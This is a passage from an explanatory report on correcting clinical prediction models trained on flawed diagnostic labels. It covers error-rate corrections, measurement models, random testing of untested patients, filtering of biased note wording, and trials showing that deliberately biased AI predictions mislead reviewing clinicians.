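In simulations with 60,000 cases, models trained on the true outcomes were 77% accurate. Models trained on the flawed labels without correction were 47% to 56% accurate. The correction raised this to between 73% and 75% when the researchers supplied the true error rates, but only to between 65% and 69% when the method estimated them. Guerdan and colleagues then added errors to real data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon. The correction did badly when they assumed that some people were certain to develop a chronic condition, because the highest risk was about 85%. It did well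 when they used the overall rate and assumed that some people had almost no risk.

The method's main difficulty with a false diagnostic sign is that it assumes the same a and b for all treated patients, and likewise for all untreated ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is sometimes unreasonable and suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to differ between groups. In the earlier example of skilled clinicians who reversed the ranking of risk, the true risk was 8% with the sign and 12% without it, but the recorded rates were 15.6% and 9.0%. Using the correct error rates for each group recovers the true risks. Using a = 5% and b = 30% for everyone gives 16.3% and 6.1%, which makes the reversal worse. No correction is possible for the invented hospital, because a and b add up to 1 in both groups and the formula divides by zero.

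A measurement model describes how the true condition produces the recorded label, which allows the errors to vary between patients. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) applied one to diabetes, using a US national survey that asked people whether they had been diagnosed and also measured their blood sugar. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. If 12% of each group had diabetes, about 8.5% of uninsured people and 10.1% of insured people would have a diagnosis, and lacking insurance would seem to protect against diabetes.

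In the measurement model, diabetes has to be more severe before an uninsured person receives a diagnosis. The researchers set the size of this difference from the earlier estimates and trained the model on diagnoses alone. Its predictions came close to those of a model trained on the blood sugar results, whereas ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk.

However, the model assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis of diabetes. Mikhaeil and colleagues explain how to relax this assumption, which a developer would have to do for a sign that leads clinicians to diagnose healthy people. The developer would then need outside estimates of how often clinicians falsely diagnose or miss the disease in patients with and without the sign, but research good enough to provide them would probably have already shown that the sign is misleading. When the error rates are unknown, a developer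 can try a range of plausible values and see how much the predictions change.

### Testing a random sample of untested patients

A hospital can also estimate how many cases are missing from its records by testing some of the patients whom clinicians would not have tested. In the earlier example of an emergency department with 10,000 patients, physicians did not test 1,000 patients with a symptom they wrongly thought was a warning and 7,200 patients without it. Suppose the hospital tests a random 400 from each group and finds 20 cases in each, or 5%. That implies 50 missed cases among the untested patients with the symptom and 360 among those without it. Physicians had already found 50 cases in patients with the symptom and 40 in patients without it. The totals are therefore 100 cases among the 2,000 patients with the symptom and 400 among the 8,000 without it, a risk of 5% in both groups.

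A developer can train on these results by weighting each sampled patient by the number of untested patients they represent, here 2.5 for those with the symptom and 18 for those without it. This requires no assumption about why physicians tested some patients and not others. Unlike the corrections for unequal testing, it also works for patients whom physicians would never have tested.

The test has to be safe enough to give to people who do not seem to need it. A blood test may be, but cardiac catheterization is not. For risky tests, a hospital could randomize only patients whose physicians are undecided about testing, but the results would then apply only to similar patients. Some patients will also refuse, which makes the sample less reliable if refusal is related to both the sign and the disease.

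### Flagging biased wording before training

Software can look for stigmatizing language in notes before a model learns from them. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label passages containing words such as "noncompliant" or "pleasant" as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral. Of these passages, 1,015 came from childbirth notes at a New York health system and 275 from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital.

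The clinicians labeled 54% of the New York passages and 60% of the Boston ones neutral, so deleting every listed word would mostly remove harmless text. "Difficult" was neutral when it described a baby's delivery but stigmatizing when it described a patient as a "difficult historian". The best classifier trained on the New York passages had an F1 score of 0.96 on other passages from the same source, but no classifier trained on them reached 0.70 on the Boston summaries. A hospital would therefore need to check the software on its own notes, and probably retrain it for each specialty.

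The classifiers detect tone, not false diagnostic associations. They would classify a note as neutral if it politely concluded from unusual eyes in a patient's drawing that the patient is suspicious. Landi and colleagues did not train a diagnostic model on filtered notes, so their results do not show whether filtering would improve such a model's decisions. Even after filtering, the writer's doubt about a patient may remain in a diagnosis or a missing test order.

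### Clinician review

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how well this works with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI and then six with it, including three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, an image that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

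Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The 2.3-point benefit from adding explanations to the biased models could easily be due to chance, although the true benefit could be as large as about 7 points. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that the biased models did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have.

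The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice, but a high score for an 80-year-old may not have looked strange, because pneumonia is more common in old age.

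A newer trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether hiding wrong predictions would help. The 259 participating clinicians saw real cases of respiratory failure, with small changes to protect patients' privacy. Some always saw the model's predictions. For others, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message leaving the decision to them. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

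| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment given for absent conditions | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The system could withhold every wrong prediction only because the researchers already knew the correct diagnoses. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, perhaps from the model's uncertainty, but a model may assign high confidence to predictions based on a false association it has copied.

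Both trials were online surveys, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. But other experiments have also found that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, explanations containing correct information misled people into agreeing with an AI's wrong conclusion. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found that people tended to rely more on incorrect recommendations when they came with explanations.

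Clinician review is weakest when the clinician and the model share a false belief, because the prediction then looks like good judgment. An explanation that correctly names the sign as the reason makes the prediction more convincing. Suppose the invented hospital's model flags everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, which means all 200 patients with the sign and nobody else. If physicians assess only the flagged patients and judge them as before, they will diagnose 60 people, of whom 6 are sick. Without the model, they found 10 of the 100 sick patients, so the hospital now finds fewer of them even though a physician has reviewed every diagnosis.

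Physician review can also undo a correction. A model trained on independent outcomes would give patients with the sign a 10% risk, the same as everyone else. A physician who believes the sign raises risk would think this too low and might overrule the model, restoring the error the developer had removed.

The trials cannot show how often this happens, because they did not measure what participants believed about particular signs. In the 2025 trial, Jabbour and colleagues also used physicians' chart reviews to determine the correct diagnoses, and those reviews could reflect the same false beliefs.

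The four-step test would help reviewers more than individual predictions do, because it shows how common the disease is in patients with and without the sign.
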